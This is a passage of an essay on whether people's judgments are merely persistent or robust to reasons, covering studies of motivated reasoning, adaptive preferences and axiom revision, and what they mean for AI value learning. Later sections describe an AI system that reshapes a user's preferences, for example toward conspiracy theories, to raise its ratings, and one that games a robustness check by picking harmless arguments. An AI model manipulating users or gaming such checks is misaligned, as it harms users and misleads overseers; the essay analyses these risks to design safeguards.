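People sometimes keep their opinions fixed on purpose. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Peirce calls this the *method of tenacity*. People who use it pick an answer, repeat it to themselves, dwell on whatever supports it and turn away with contempt from anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it converted him from free trade to protectionism. The friend argued that Peirce was no economist and so could easily be taken in by fallacies, yet he already agreed that free trade was the true doctrine and didn't want to believe something false.

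The friend assumes that free trade is right in order to exclude evidence about whether it is. Each step of the reasoning sounds prudent, since amateurs do fall for bad arguments, but a protectionist could give the same advice about a free-trade newspaper. Anyone who follows such advice will have a very steady opinion, whether or not that opinion is right.

Peirce is surprisingly tolerant of this. He writes that an ostrich with its head in the sand may be taking the happiest course, and that if a man manages to keep every unsettling fact out of sight, he does not see what can be said against it. He is harsher in another passage from the same essay, quoted in Epoché Magazine's *C.S. Peirce on Science and Belief*, where he calls refusing to examine a belief's support "quite as immoral as it is disadvantageous". The two remarks are compatible if the harsher one is aimed at people who, like Peirce's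 friend, admit that there is a truth they could miss.

Peirce expected tenacity to fail in practice. Unless people live as hermits, they notice that others think differently, and in a saner moment it occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.

An experiment on health care gives less reason for optimism. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, recruited 547 students and local residents for four weekly sessions. In the first week, some participants read two articles arguing that universal government insurance would reduce inequality, and others read two arguing that it would cost too much. In the fourth week, each group read the opposite argument. Random assignment determined both which argument people read first and what they did in the two weeks between: some read about unrelated subjects, some had 15 minutes to browse 35 articles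 freely, and some read more articles that repeated the first argument.

Participants rated their support for government insurance from 1 to 7 in the first and last weeks:

| Weeks two and three | Inequality first, costs last | Costs first, inequality last |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 5.43 → 4.47 | 3.75 → 5.35 |
| Free choice of articles | 5.56 → 5.19 | 3.74 → 3.95 |
| More of the first argument | 5.63 → 5.40 | 3.50 → 3.82 |

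A comparison group that read nothing about health care stayed at about 4.9. People who spent the middle weeks on unrelated subjects ended up agreeing with whatever they had read last. People who could browse kept their first opinion, and neither of the small changes in that row is statistically significant. By the end, both browsing groups had read both arguments but were still 1.24 points apart. Because people were randomly assigned to a starting side, the merits of government insurance cannot explain why both opinions were stable.

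The browsing was only mildly one-sided. People opened about eight articles a session, and on average only about one made either of the two arguments. Those who had started with inequality read roughly one more article on that side than on the other in each session. Those who had started with costs read 0.70 and then 0.84 more articles on the costs side. Both groups became about one point more certain of their opinions, and they rated the final week's opposing articles as less effective than the comparison group did. They were also less willing to leave an email address to receive more information.

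Druckman and colleagues conclude that a stable opinion may reflect biased searching rather than a considered view of the alternatives. Their experiment makes a good case that this can happen, but it is less clear how much of the stability came from one-sided reading. People who had read both arguments in the first week browsed evenly and also became more certain. Among the browsers, the slant of their reading in the third week only weakly predicted their final opinion after the researchers controlled for their first opinion. The last row of the table is firmer evidence, because the researchers imposed the one-sided reading in that condition and the first opinion also held.

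### How people defend a judgment they cannot shield

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied how people respond to opposing arguments. In two experiments, 126 and 136 students rated the strength of eight arguments about gun control or affirmative action, four on each side. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside and be ready to explain the controversy to other students.

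Participants still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger, although the two sets had equal average ratings across the samples. The bias was large and consistent among the most politically knowledgeable third, but small or absent in most comparisons among the least knowledgeable. People with more knowledge or stronger opinions also spent 25–50% longer on the arguments they disagreed with. When asked to write down their thoughts, students in the second experiment listed far more about opposing arguments, and almost all of these were criticisms.

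After reading this balanced set, the most knowledgeable students who had rated arguments about affirmative action were on average 27% more extreme than before. The students whose ratings had been most even-handed did not become more extreme.

These results are awkward for any definition of robustness that relies on "competent engagement". The most knowledgeable students read the opposing arguments closely, thought hard about them and could explain what was wrong with them. They would have looked the most competent to an observer, but they seem to have used their skill mainly to defend the views they already held. Competence evidently requires people to apply their knowledge and effort to the arguments on both sides.

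Taber and Lodge acknowledge that such skepticism can be reasonable. The arguments came from lobby groups and political parties, and an opinion that someone has thought about for years may deserve more trust than a lobbyist's paragraph. Similarly, a person standing in a snowstorm may sensibly ignore a thermometer that reads 40°C. This reasoning justifies keeping an opinion but not strengthening it. A person who dismisses the thermometer because it is obviously cold can't then treat the faulty reading as further evidence of the cold. Some of the students may have made a similar mistake with the arguments they rejected, although they may also have learned something new from the arguments they accepted.

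### Preferences that adjust to poor options

Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if a person forms or changes it to suit the options available, as when the fox in Aesop's fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Unlike an opinion about gun control, an adaptive preference may never be challenged, because the person no longer wants what others would argue for.

The serious cases involve injustice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work, care and obedience at face value where inequality has shaped them. Marta, a hypothetical example, grew up in a town where women could not train as pharmacists. At fifty she cleans offices, says she prefers it and thinks she would have hated standing behind a counter.

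There is a good case for discounting what Marta says. Her preference seems to depend on which jobs were open to her, not on what the jobs are like. If we take it at face value, the people who kept her out of pharmacy can point to her contentment as proof that they did no harm. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* adds that some people in her position reason badly by changing the meaning of the reasons behind their preference. Perhaps Marta once wanted to be a pharmacist for the responsibility, meaning that patients would rely on her judgment. Now she says that cleaning gives her responsibility, meaning that she has the keys. She may not notice that her standard has changed because she still uses the same word for it.

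But discounting every adaptive preference would be a mistake. A runner with a ruined knee may take up swimming and come to love it. The injury is why she started, but it is no reason to conclude that she doesn't really want to swim. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. His later *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) adds that the person should reflect on how the preference arose as well as on what it is for.

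Bruckner also distinguishes what caused a preference from what sustains it. Marta might learn exactly how the town's rules shaped her ambitions and still like cleaning, because the offices are quiet and she is home by noon. She would then have reasons for a preference that began as an adjustment. The same holds for moral convictions. Most people learn to hate cruelty before they can argue about it, and this doesn't count against their conviction if they later understand why cruelty is bad.

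Marta's appraisal of her preference comes from the same upbringing as the preference itself. If the town also taught her that counter work is unsuitable for women, she may examine her preference and its history and approve of both. Changing her options can help a little. If someone offers Marta a paid training place and she takes it, her old preference depended on the lack of such an offer. If she declines, she may have good reasons or she may be entrenched, and we can't tell which from the offer alone.

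### Requiring a judgment to respond to reasons

Ruth and Hugo differ in what they would have done if the accounts had been different, so a test has to change the accounts. Let $r$ be a consideration that a person gives in support of judgment $J$, and let $r^*$ be the same consideration with the facts altered so that the person's own principles demand a different verdict. The judgment should then meet two conditions:

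$$F(J, r) = J \quad \text{and} \quad F(J, r^*) \neq J.$$

The first is survival, with $r$ standing for each actual input in $R$. The second is responsiveness to reasons.

Suppose Ruth and Hugo both tell the organizer that the donation should go to whichever charity needs it more. The nets charity is short of money and the sanctuary has eight years of running costs in the bank, so they both vote for the nets. The organizer then asks them to imagine that the nets charity has eight years of reserves and the sanctuary will close in March without the donation. By their principle, the donation should now go to the sanctuary. Ruth switches, but Hugo still picks the nets, explaining that people matter more than donkeys.

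This may be a genuine reason that he hadn't thought to mention, so the organizer should not give up on him yet. She describes a new choice between the rich nets charity and a vaccine charity that is about to run out of money and would save more lives with the donation. Hugo has now said that need matters and that people matter, and both principles favor the vaccines. If he chooses the nets again and gives a third reason, it looks increasingly as though he decides how to vote first and finds reasons afterward.

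The organizer also needs to change something irrelevant, such as which leaflet is on top. Ruth's vote should stay the same. Leo, who has no real view, switches with the leaflets, and without this check he might seem to respond to reasons. Sennett similarly notes about Brandt's procedure that drugs and conditioning can also change what people want, so a desire that changes when someone hears the facts hasn't necessarily changed *because of* the facts.

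Most experiments on moral persuasion keep the facts of the case fixed. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then showed them reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Someone who keeps their choice after reading the opposing reasons may be entrenched or may have chosen well. Changing the dilemma so that their own reason no longer applies would help show which.

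### What can go wrong with the test

People tend to stick to an answer once they have given it. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* finds that people do revise a first verdict when they learn new context, but it also lists several known effects that could hold them back, including a preference for whatever they have already chosen and a tendency to adjust too little from a starting point. The organizer could reduce these effects by waiting a few weeks before describing the altered accounts, or by starting with the altered accounts for half of the staff.

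Asking for reasons can also change the judgment. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people's choices in moral dilemmas depended more on moral norms when they thought about their reasons. A person may therefore seem more responsive during the test than they are on an ordinary day.

The hardest problem is that people may not accept the altered facts. Psychologists call it *moral dumbfounding* when people stick to a moral judgment although they can't give a reason for it, typically about a taboo act that the experimenter describes as harmless. In one of the studies in *Just wrong?*, 37 of 42 participants condemned a taboo act at first, and 37 condemned it when they judged it again later. They may have had reasons for this rather than merely entrenched judgments, because they privately doubted that the act was harmless or thought that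 breaking the norm was wrong in itself. When one group of researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, hardly any dumbfounding remained.

*Reasons or rationalizations* disputes that exclusion because people can agree with a reason without having relied on it. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, defend the view that people's judgments are based on reasons. The practical lesson for the altered-facts test is to ask people whether they believe the alteration. If Hugo suspects that the nets charity's eight years of reserves are an accounting trick, we can't tell from his unchanged vote whether he responds to reasons.

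### Whose reasons count?

Brandt could object that this repair brings back the value judgments he had worked to remove, since someone must decide which reasons are good. Derek Parfit (2001) holds that facts provide reasons, whereas the rationality of a desire depends on what the person believes. If responsiveness means responding to the reasons there really are, Brandt would be right, because the tester would need a view about what those are. Damage to a drinker's liver would then count against drinking even if the drinker attached no importance to it.

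The test Ruth and Hugo took is less demanding because it uses their own principles. Sennett's alcoholic still fails it, provided he wants his family and job back and thinks this matters more than drinking. By his own standards, the losses should have changed what he wants, and they haven't. A drinker who cares about nothing except oblivion would pass.

The test also lets through people with bad principles. Suppose Bob sincerely believes that poor people deserve longer sentences. When he learns that the homeless thief is secretly rich, he cuts the ten years at once. His judgment changes as his principle requires, so he passes the test even though the principle is a prejudice. The test does at least reveal the principle, so other people can argue with it and Bob can compare it with his other beliefs.

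A different objection is that some commitments should not depend on the facts. Most people would think less of a father whose love for his daughter varied with her exam results, or of an official who would torture prisoners if the benefits were large enough. It would be a mistake for the test to count against a father or official who stayed firm in these cases, but it doesn't, because neither holds a principle that makes exam results or benefits decisive. Other facts should still matter to them. If the daughter would be happier living abroad, the father's love should lead him to help her go, and the official should not object to a painful operation that the patient has agreed to.

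Hugo might then say that his commitment to the nets is unconditional too. He could be sincere, for example if he had promised his old headmaster to support them for life. The organizer need not call him irrational, and Sennett's non-rational category seems to fit such a commitment. But she should stop treating his careful reading of the accounts as evidence for the nets, because by his own description the accounts did not affect his vote.

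### Approving of one's own goals

An agent's approval of its own goal can't show that the goal is good. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an imaginary agent that values only paperclips. An agent is *reflectively stable* in some respect if, when able to rewrite its own code or build a successor, it would create only versions that think the same way in that respect. The paperclip agent is stable in its goal because a successor with any other goal would probably make fewer paperclips. An agent that wanted only postage stamps would be stable for the same reason.

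The paperclip agent would even pass the altered-facts test. If it prefers one factory because that factory makes more paperclips, and then learns that another makes more, it will switch. Its choices respond to its principle, but it has no other principle with which to criticize that one. People usually have several values, and reflection can correct them only to the extent that they conflict. The alcoholic's wish to keep his family gives him a reason to oppose the craving, and Marta's old idea of responsibility might give her a reason to reconsider her job.

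This matters for proposals that judge an AI system by whether people are satisfied afterward. Among other conditions, Kanwal and Tran require *reflective endorsement*, which means that the person's dissatisfaction $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$ must stay small, where $\tau$ is everything that happened during the interaction and $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end of it. A system that hardened someone's preferences early on and then satisfied them could easily meet this condition. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and ruling out such a system would depend on those limits, because the person would approve of the outcome by their final preferences. It would help to ask whether the same person would also have endorsed a history that went badly by the standards they held at the start. If so, their approval of what actually happened is very weak evidence in the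 system's favor.

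## Which of the two a value learner can measure

Engineers can measure persistence directly from a value learner's record, but they can only estimate robustness. The record contains only what happened: the questions people saw, the answers they gave and when they gave them. Robustness depends on whether someone would also have endorsed a worse history that never happened.

If a labeler chooses between the same two chatbot answers in March and again in June, comparing her recorded choices shows whether her judgment persisted. However, a misclick can make an unchanged judgment look changed.

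Robustness depends on how she would respond to every input in $R$, most of which she will never meet. If the engineers show her one argument and ask again, they learn the value of $F$ for that argument. For every other argument, they would need to know what she would have said. They can't find out by showing her the rest in turn, because she reads the second argument with the first still in mind. Her answer is then $F(F(J, r_1), r_2)$, which may differ from $F(J, r_2)$. Strictly speaking, each person can react to only one input from their original starting point.

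A complete test also has to cover combinations of facts, since the patient who asked for a pill changed the request only after learning two facts together. Ten facts form 1,023 combinations, counting each fact alone, and thirty form more than a billion. In practice, a researcher tries some challenges, counts how many leave the judgment unchanged, and draws a conclusion about the rest.

### What ten survived challenges establish

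Suppose a researcher draws challenges at random from a large pool, and a judgment would fail a fraction $p$ of them. If the challenges are independent, the chance that it survives $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$. When a judgment does survive all $n$, we can ask how large $p$ could be before that run of successes becomes too surprising to believe. By the usual convention, "too surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

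$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Challenges survived | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After ten successes, the judgment might still fail a quarter of the challenges in the pool. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 challenges. At five minutes each, that is about 25 hours of one person's time for a single judgment.

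The bound applies only to the pool the researcher drew from. The padded collection described earlier contains ninety-nine facts about the weather and one comparison between Bob's two sentences. Thirty random draws from it would miss the comparison about 74% of the time. The researcher would then report that Bob's ten-year sentence fails less than 9.5% of the challenges. This would be true, since it fails 1%, but the one challenge it fails is the only one in the pool relevant to the sentence.

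Challenges put to one person are not independent, either. Thirty challenges may be three arguments, each worded ten ways. If someone who can answer one wording of an argument can answer the other nine, $n$ is effectively 3 and the bound is 63%.

Stubbornness does more damage. Let $q$ be the chance that a person decided before the session not to budge. The probability of surviving $n$ challenges is then

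$$q + (1-q)(1-p)^n,$$

which never falls below $q$. If $q$ is 10%, a perfect record always has at least a 10% chance of occurring, even when an open-minded version of the same person would fail every challenge. No number of survived challenges can then produce a useful 95% bound. The researcher first needs evidence that the person is listening, for instance by changing the facts to see whether the answer changes when it should.

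Putting one challenge to each of thirty people solves the problem of independence, but the result describes the group rather than any one person. If 90% of the judgments survive, everyone might yield to a tenth of the challenges, or a tenth of the people might yield to any challenge.

### Giving people arguments against their choices

Some of the earliest experiments of this kind concern an *axiom* of decision theory, a rule that consistent choices are supposed to obey. The *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage defended, tells people to ignore any outcome that will be the same whichever option they choose. The economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices in which many people break it. In a standard version, someone draws one of 100 tickets and chooses first between A and B, then between C and D:

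| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D, which violates the principle. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, so the principle allows A with C, or B with D. Allais thought A and D were a reasonable pair, because A offers a certain million and C doesn't. Savage broke the principle when Allais tested him, and then changed his answer. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes him: "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error."

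In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. Participants chose, read an argument for the position they had not taken, and chose again. Few changed their answers, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues note that the experiment had only 29 participants and no money at stake, but that more recent work with paid choices supports the result.

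In one such repetition, 44% of the 147 people switched between obeying and breaking the principle after reading an argument against their first choice, but the share who broke it stayed at 41%. Of the 60 people who broke it at first, 32 obeyed it after reading an argument in its favor. Of the 87 who obeyed it at first, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument.

That is a high rate of change for one short argument, and it suggests that many of these choices were not robust even over a very small $R$. But each person read only the case against their own choice and answered again straight away, without hearing a reply to it. Someone who switched might have switched back after hearing one. The people who didn't switch had withstood only one challenge, which gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate.

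### Letting people revise choices that break their own rules

People may defer to an experimenter's argument out of politeness or embarrassment. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by confronting participants with rules the participants had chosen themselves. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first considered six standard axioms. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. For each axiom, participants decided whether to let it determine a future choice or to make that choice themselves. About 85% chose to use the axiom. The researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would pick C over A in the same situation, and only about 10% accepted those.

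Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. People who had endorsed an axiom violated it about as often as people who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each conflict between an axiom and their choices on one screen. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or change nothing, and any of these decisions could determine what they earned.

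| What people did about a clash | Standard axioms (468 clashes) | Opposite rules (124 clashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the clash in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

This is reflective equilibrium on a small scale. When people did reconcile their choices with a standard axiom, they usually kept the axiom and changed the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as cases in which people regarded their original choices as mistakes.

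The right-hand column is a reason to be careful with that reading. When people's choices clashed with an absurd rule, they changed them to obey it a fifth of the time. Those who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40% of clashes and to fit the opposite in 19%. So a good part of the 47% may come from a general willingness to follow whatever rule is on the screen.

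In an online version with 500 people and one of the harder axioms, the difference disappeared. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of clashes and to fit its opposite in 31%. Online participants were probably less attentive and may not have understood the rules, but people who label data for AI systems also work at a screen, often in a hurry.

The procedure included no arguments, so participants never heard why a sensible person might want to break an axiom. They reconsidered only when they had accepted an axiom and then broken it. Anyone who had rejected the axiom from the start had no chance to confirm or withdraw that view.

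Herweg and colleagues changed both features. Their main analysis covers 237 people in Bonn and four axioms. They left out the absurd rules, which might have made the standard ones look good by comparison, and let everyone reconsider everything. They also displayed the lotteries to show why breaking an axiom could be tempting. In one pair, both lotteries pay €30 equally often, but one pays €9 slightly more often and therefore has better odds. However, on 20 of the 100 tickets, it pays nothing while the other pays €30. Someone who dreads regretting that outcome might knowingly take the lottery with the worse odds.

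Herweg and colleagues found the reverse balance, classing about 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret as intentional and 30% as mistakes. When they repeated the analysis using only cases in which people had endorsed the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom (for transitivity, from 73% to 43%). Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore seems to depend on which people's reconsiderations are counted.

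The label "intentional" also does not show that a person reflected. A violation counted as intentional if the person broke the axiom, ended up not endorsing it, and still broke it after the chance to revise. This describes someone who thought hard and stood by their choices, but also someone who rejected the axiom at the outset and clicked through the revision screens without reading them.

Herweg and colleagues considered whether people had just grown tired. They found that people had changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes, which is some evidence of thought. But in the other 71%, people ended with the view of the axiom they had started with, and for many of them the experiment may have recorded only persistence over an hour or so.

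### Asking people to think harder

Philosophers have made the related claim that people's quick answers to thought experiments in surveys don't count against a theory, because careful answers would be different. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested whether encouraging people to think carefully changes their answers. In one of their four cases, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to be right. Most philosophers hold that she doesn't know what time it is, but many other people think she does.

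The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group, which simply answered, or to one of several other groups. People in those groups had to wait 40 to 60 seconds, expected double pay for the "right" answer, expected to explain their reasoning, or solved a math puzzle first. Among 179 people who judged the clock case, they found no reliable difference between the groups.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 264 people, using only the control, pay and explanation groups. This time the groups differed, but the people who expected extra pay had moved away from the philosophers' answer. In a third experiment, they asked 385 people about a student who gives the right date in an exam without much conviction. The way people were encouraged to think did not affect whether they thought she knew the date or whether they thought she believed it. Across all four cases, encouraging reflection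 made almost no difference.

These results can't show how many individuals would have revised their answers, because each person answered only once. Two groups can have the same average even if reflection changes many people's answers, as long as the changes in each direction roughly balance. This happened among the 147 people who read arguments about the sure-thing principle, where the matching figures of 41% before and 41% after would, on their own, have suggested that the arguments had no effect.

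The researchers also gave people little to reflect on. A minute's wait provides time but no new fact, argument or comparison, so $R$ is almost empty. Kneer and colleagues call this a "thin" kind of reflection and set aside thicker kinds, such as a Socratic conversation in which someone varies the example and draws out what an answer implies. They doubt that philosophers' own judgments usually come from anything so demanding. That is a fair reply to philosophers who claim special authority for their intuitions, but it is less helpful for a value learner, which must estimate what people would think after hearing something new.

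### How the questioning changes the judgment

Unlike weighing a sack of flour, testing a judgment by challenging it may change the judgment or the person who holds it.

Some of this change is welcome, because a person who works out what transitivity implies has learned something that an idealized preference should include. But the new answer could also reflect fatigue. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of clashes in place at their first opportunity to revise choices under an axiom and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they accepted more rules and had more clashes to deal with. The share they left in place rose from 33% to 65%. By the end, an unresolved clash was poor evidence that someone still endorsed both the rule and the choices.

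People also defer to rules, as suggested by the revisions that favored absurd ones. There is further evidence in the online experiment, where participants took a test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. Low scorers changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for high scorers. This may be because low scorers were more attached to the axiom, or because they found it easier to let a rule decide.

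The way options are presented can affect what people choose, even when nobody argues for anything. When the display linked each payment to particular tickets, 52% of the participants in Bonn chose a lottery with plainly worse odds at least once. When Herweg and colleagues showed the same lotteries to 112 other people as simple lists of payments and probabilities, nobody did. Whoever designs the display can therefore change how many "mistakes" there are to correct.

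The problem becomes more serious if an AI system designs the screen and earns rewards for the answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a formal statement. In their model, $\theta_t$ is a person's state of mind at step $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is how the person in that state rates what the system does. The system's actions can change $\theta$. Write $x_t$ for what happens at step $t$, that is, the system's action and the change it brings about. A system that tries to please people at every moment over $H$ steps maximizes the total

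$$R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(x_{H-1}),$$

in which each step gets the rating the person would give it at the time.

In their example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. The user hates this at first and rates it −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates it +100. After three steps the total is +100, and over any period longer than two steps the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories every time.

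Judging every step by the user's *initial* preferences protects this user, since the system then never shows him such material. But if a user arrives already believing in conspiracy theories, the system would follow the same rule and show him more of them forever, whatever he might later have come to think. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system would do nothing in many situations.

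They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks welcome. Suppose the system prescribes exercises that a patient hates at the first session and values from then on. The ratings are again −100 followed by a series of +100s, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the system has manipulated someone or helped them.

The same difficulty applies to a system that tests judgments by arguing with people. If 20 arguments in a pool of 100 would change a person's mind about a judgment, the judgment will survive ten arguments drawn at random about one time in ten. A system that chooses the arguments itself can make the judgment survive every time by picking only from the harmless 80, or make it fail by including one of the other 20. If engineers reward the system for collecting labels that survive reflection, it has an incentive to learn which arguments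 are harmless, and it can exploit this knowledge without lying.

A partial remedy is to have someone else choose the pool of arguments and draw from it before the system sees the person's answer. The pool should contain the best arguments on each side and a few absurd ones, so that researchers can estimate how often people change their answers no matter how bad the argument is. This would stop the system from choosing convenient arguments, but somebody still has to decide what goes into the pool.

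### Systems that ask people to reflect

Recent systems try to draw out more considered preferences by talking with people or interrupting them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes one that builds a separate reward model for each person. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent gather apples in a small grid of four orchards, each with its own owner, and judged whether the agent was behaving respectfully.

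The system begins by showing the user a varied set of examples and asking for comments. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others to consider. The user explains why these do or don't matter. If the user's definition of respect has changed, they can go through the examples again. Once the user confirms that the definition is stable, the system asks about the cases that are hardest for it to classify. A language model given the whole conversation then acts as the reward model for new behavior.

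After the conversation, each person labeled 50 scenarios. The personal reward models matched these labels with a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. Balanced accuracy gives respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. In a second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the figures were 65% and 53%. The system relied on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models could do.

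The design has a limitation that a better model would not fix. Participants labeled the scenarios only after the dialogue, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions shaped some participants' definitions of respect. If the system suggests that collecting garbage is respectful, and the user agrees and labels the scenarios accordingly, a reward model given the conversation will predict those labels well whether the dialogue uncovered an opinion the user already had or gave the user a new one. The gain in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the dialogue helps predict what people say next, but weak evidence that those answers are closer to what they would accept on full reflection.

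Nobody challenged the finished definitions. The system treated a definition as stable because the user said it was, and to save time the researchers allowed only one extra round of reflection, which seven of the 21 people used. A simple check would be to assign the suggestions at random. If people who hear about garbage end up with a different idea of respect from people who hear about orchard boundaries, the system's suggestions are influencing the definitions it records.

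*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that brings reflection into everyday use of YouTube Shorts, an endless feed of brief videos. The extension is meant to show people what they would want after reflection instead of whatever holds their attention. If someone watches several video-game clips and then clicks "dislike" on one, it may offer to avoid such clips in future. It also asks whether borderline videos fit a preference and occasionally summarizes what the person has been watching.

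In a 10-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to state or change their preferences. The Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The other seven made one refinement in total, and one person forgot the system was there. About 49% of the videos in the Compass feeds matched what people had asked to see more of, compared with 20% in the other group.

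The study makes a good case that people revise their stated preferences more often when a system prompts them at the right moment. The periodic summaries come closest to a real test because they can reveal a pattern that no single video would, just as comparing Bob's two sentences revealed his. However, Compass also changes the feed people are reflecting on. When it finds too few videos that match a stated preference, it imitates the user's viewing habits in the background to attract more, and inserts some directly if necessary. A user who asks for science facts will see more of them and may then decide to add history. The user could have discovered something they like, or the system could have cultivated the taste.

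Over the five sessions, people also became less likely to reject the system's prompts, by about three percentage points per session. Barua and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions had become more accurate, but people may equally have got used to accepting them.

Like the dialogue system, Compass records what people say after a prompt and doesn't test whether they would give the same answers after being challenged. It could test this fairly easily by giving a user who has just asked to avoid video games the best case for keeping them, perhaps that they are what he and his brother talk about, and then asking him to decide again.

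## What a delayed-label protocol certifies

Asking someone the same question again a week later requires no arguments and nobody to write them, so it is the easiest check to add to a labeling project. A *delayed label* is a rating or choice that engineers collect, or collect again, some time after the first response. The protocol has four steps:

1. A labeler gives a first label, for example by choosing itinerary A over itinerary B from a travel chatbot.
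2. The engineers wait for a few days or weeks.
3. They put the same question to the same person, with the first answer either hidden or on the screen.
4. They compare the two labels, then keep the first, replace it with the second, or change how much weight it gets in training.

If the first answer is hidden, the second is closer to an independent reading, although people may still remember what they chose. If the first answer is visible, people can correct a slip, but they may also repeat themselves to look consistent. Swapping the two options helps, because someone who always picks the one on the left will then contradict themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again much later with the two responses swapped. Every repeat came within one point of the original, which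 the paper counts as high stability. That is a generous standard, since if the first rating was 3, a random second rating would come within one point of it 60% of the time.

Step four also involves a judgment about what a changed answer means. Engineers who keep only the matching labels treat every change as noise, while those who replace the first label with the second treat every change as an improvement. They can also train on both labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two contradictory labels have the joint probability $P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$, which is highest when the two scores are equal, so training pushes the reward model to score A and B about equally. That is appropriate if the labeler can't decide, but not if the labeler has since discovered that A sends travelers to a closed airport.

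Engineers can also use a few repeats to decide what to do with a whole class of labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* set aside all slight preferences and kept only 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had favored one side. The evidence for doing so was thin, since the repeats came from ten people, and a gap as large as that between their strong and slight choices would arise by chance about one time in six.

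In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how well annotators agree with themselves as well as with one another. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) explains what self-agreement shows, using the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability, reproducibility and accuracy. A retest measures stability, which is an annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels. Reproducibility is agreement between annotators, and accuracy is agreement with a known standard. Unstable labels will score badly on all three, but an annotator's labels can be perfectly stable and still be wrong.

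### What can happen during the wait

Suppose a labeler called Ines chooses itinerary A on Monday and answers the same question again two weeks later.

| What happened in between | Why she might choose A again | Why she might switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| She forgot the details | A appeals to her just as it did before | She no longer remembers the mistake she noticed in B |
| Her mood changed | She likes A in any mood | She is tired, and B is shorter |
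| She got new information | She reads good reviews of A's hotel | She reads that A's hotel has closed |
| She saw the outcome | She took trip A and enjoyed it | She took trip A and missed two trains |
| She reflected | She asked herself what she wants from a holiday, and A still suits her | She realized that she wants a rest, and A has three museums a day |

If she chooses A again, the engineers' record contains the same two labels whichever of the five things happened, or if nothing happened. A switch to B is equally ambiguous, since it could result from a useful discovery or a bad night's sleep.

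### Second ratings after people have used the advice

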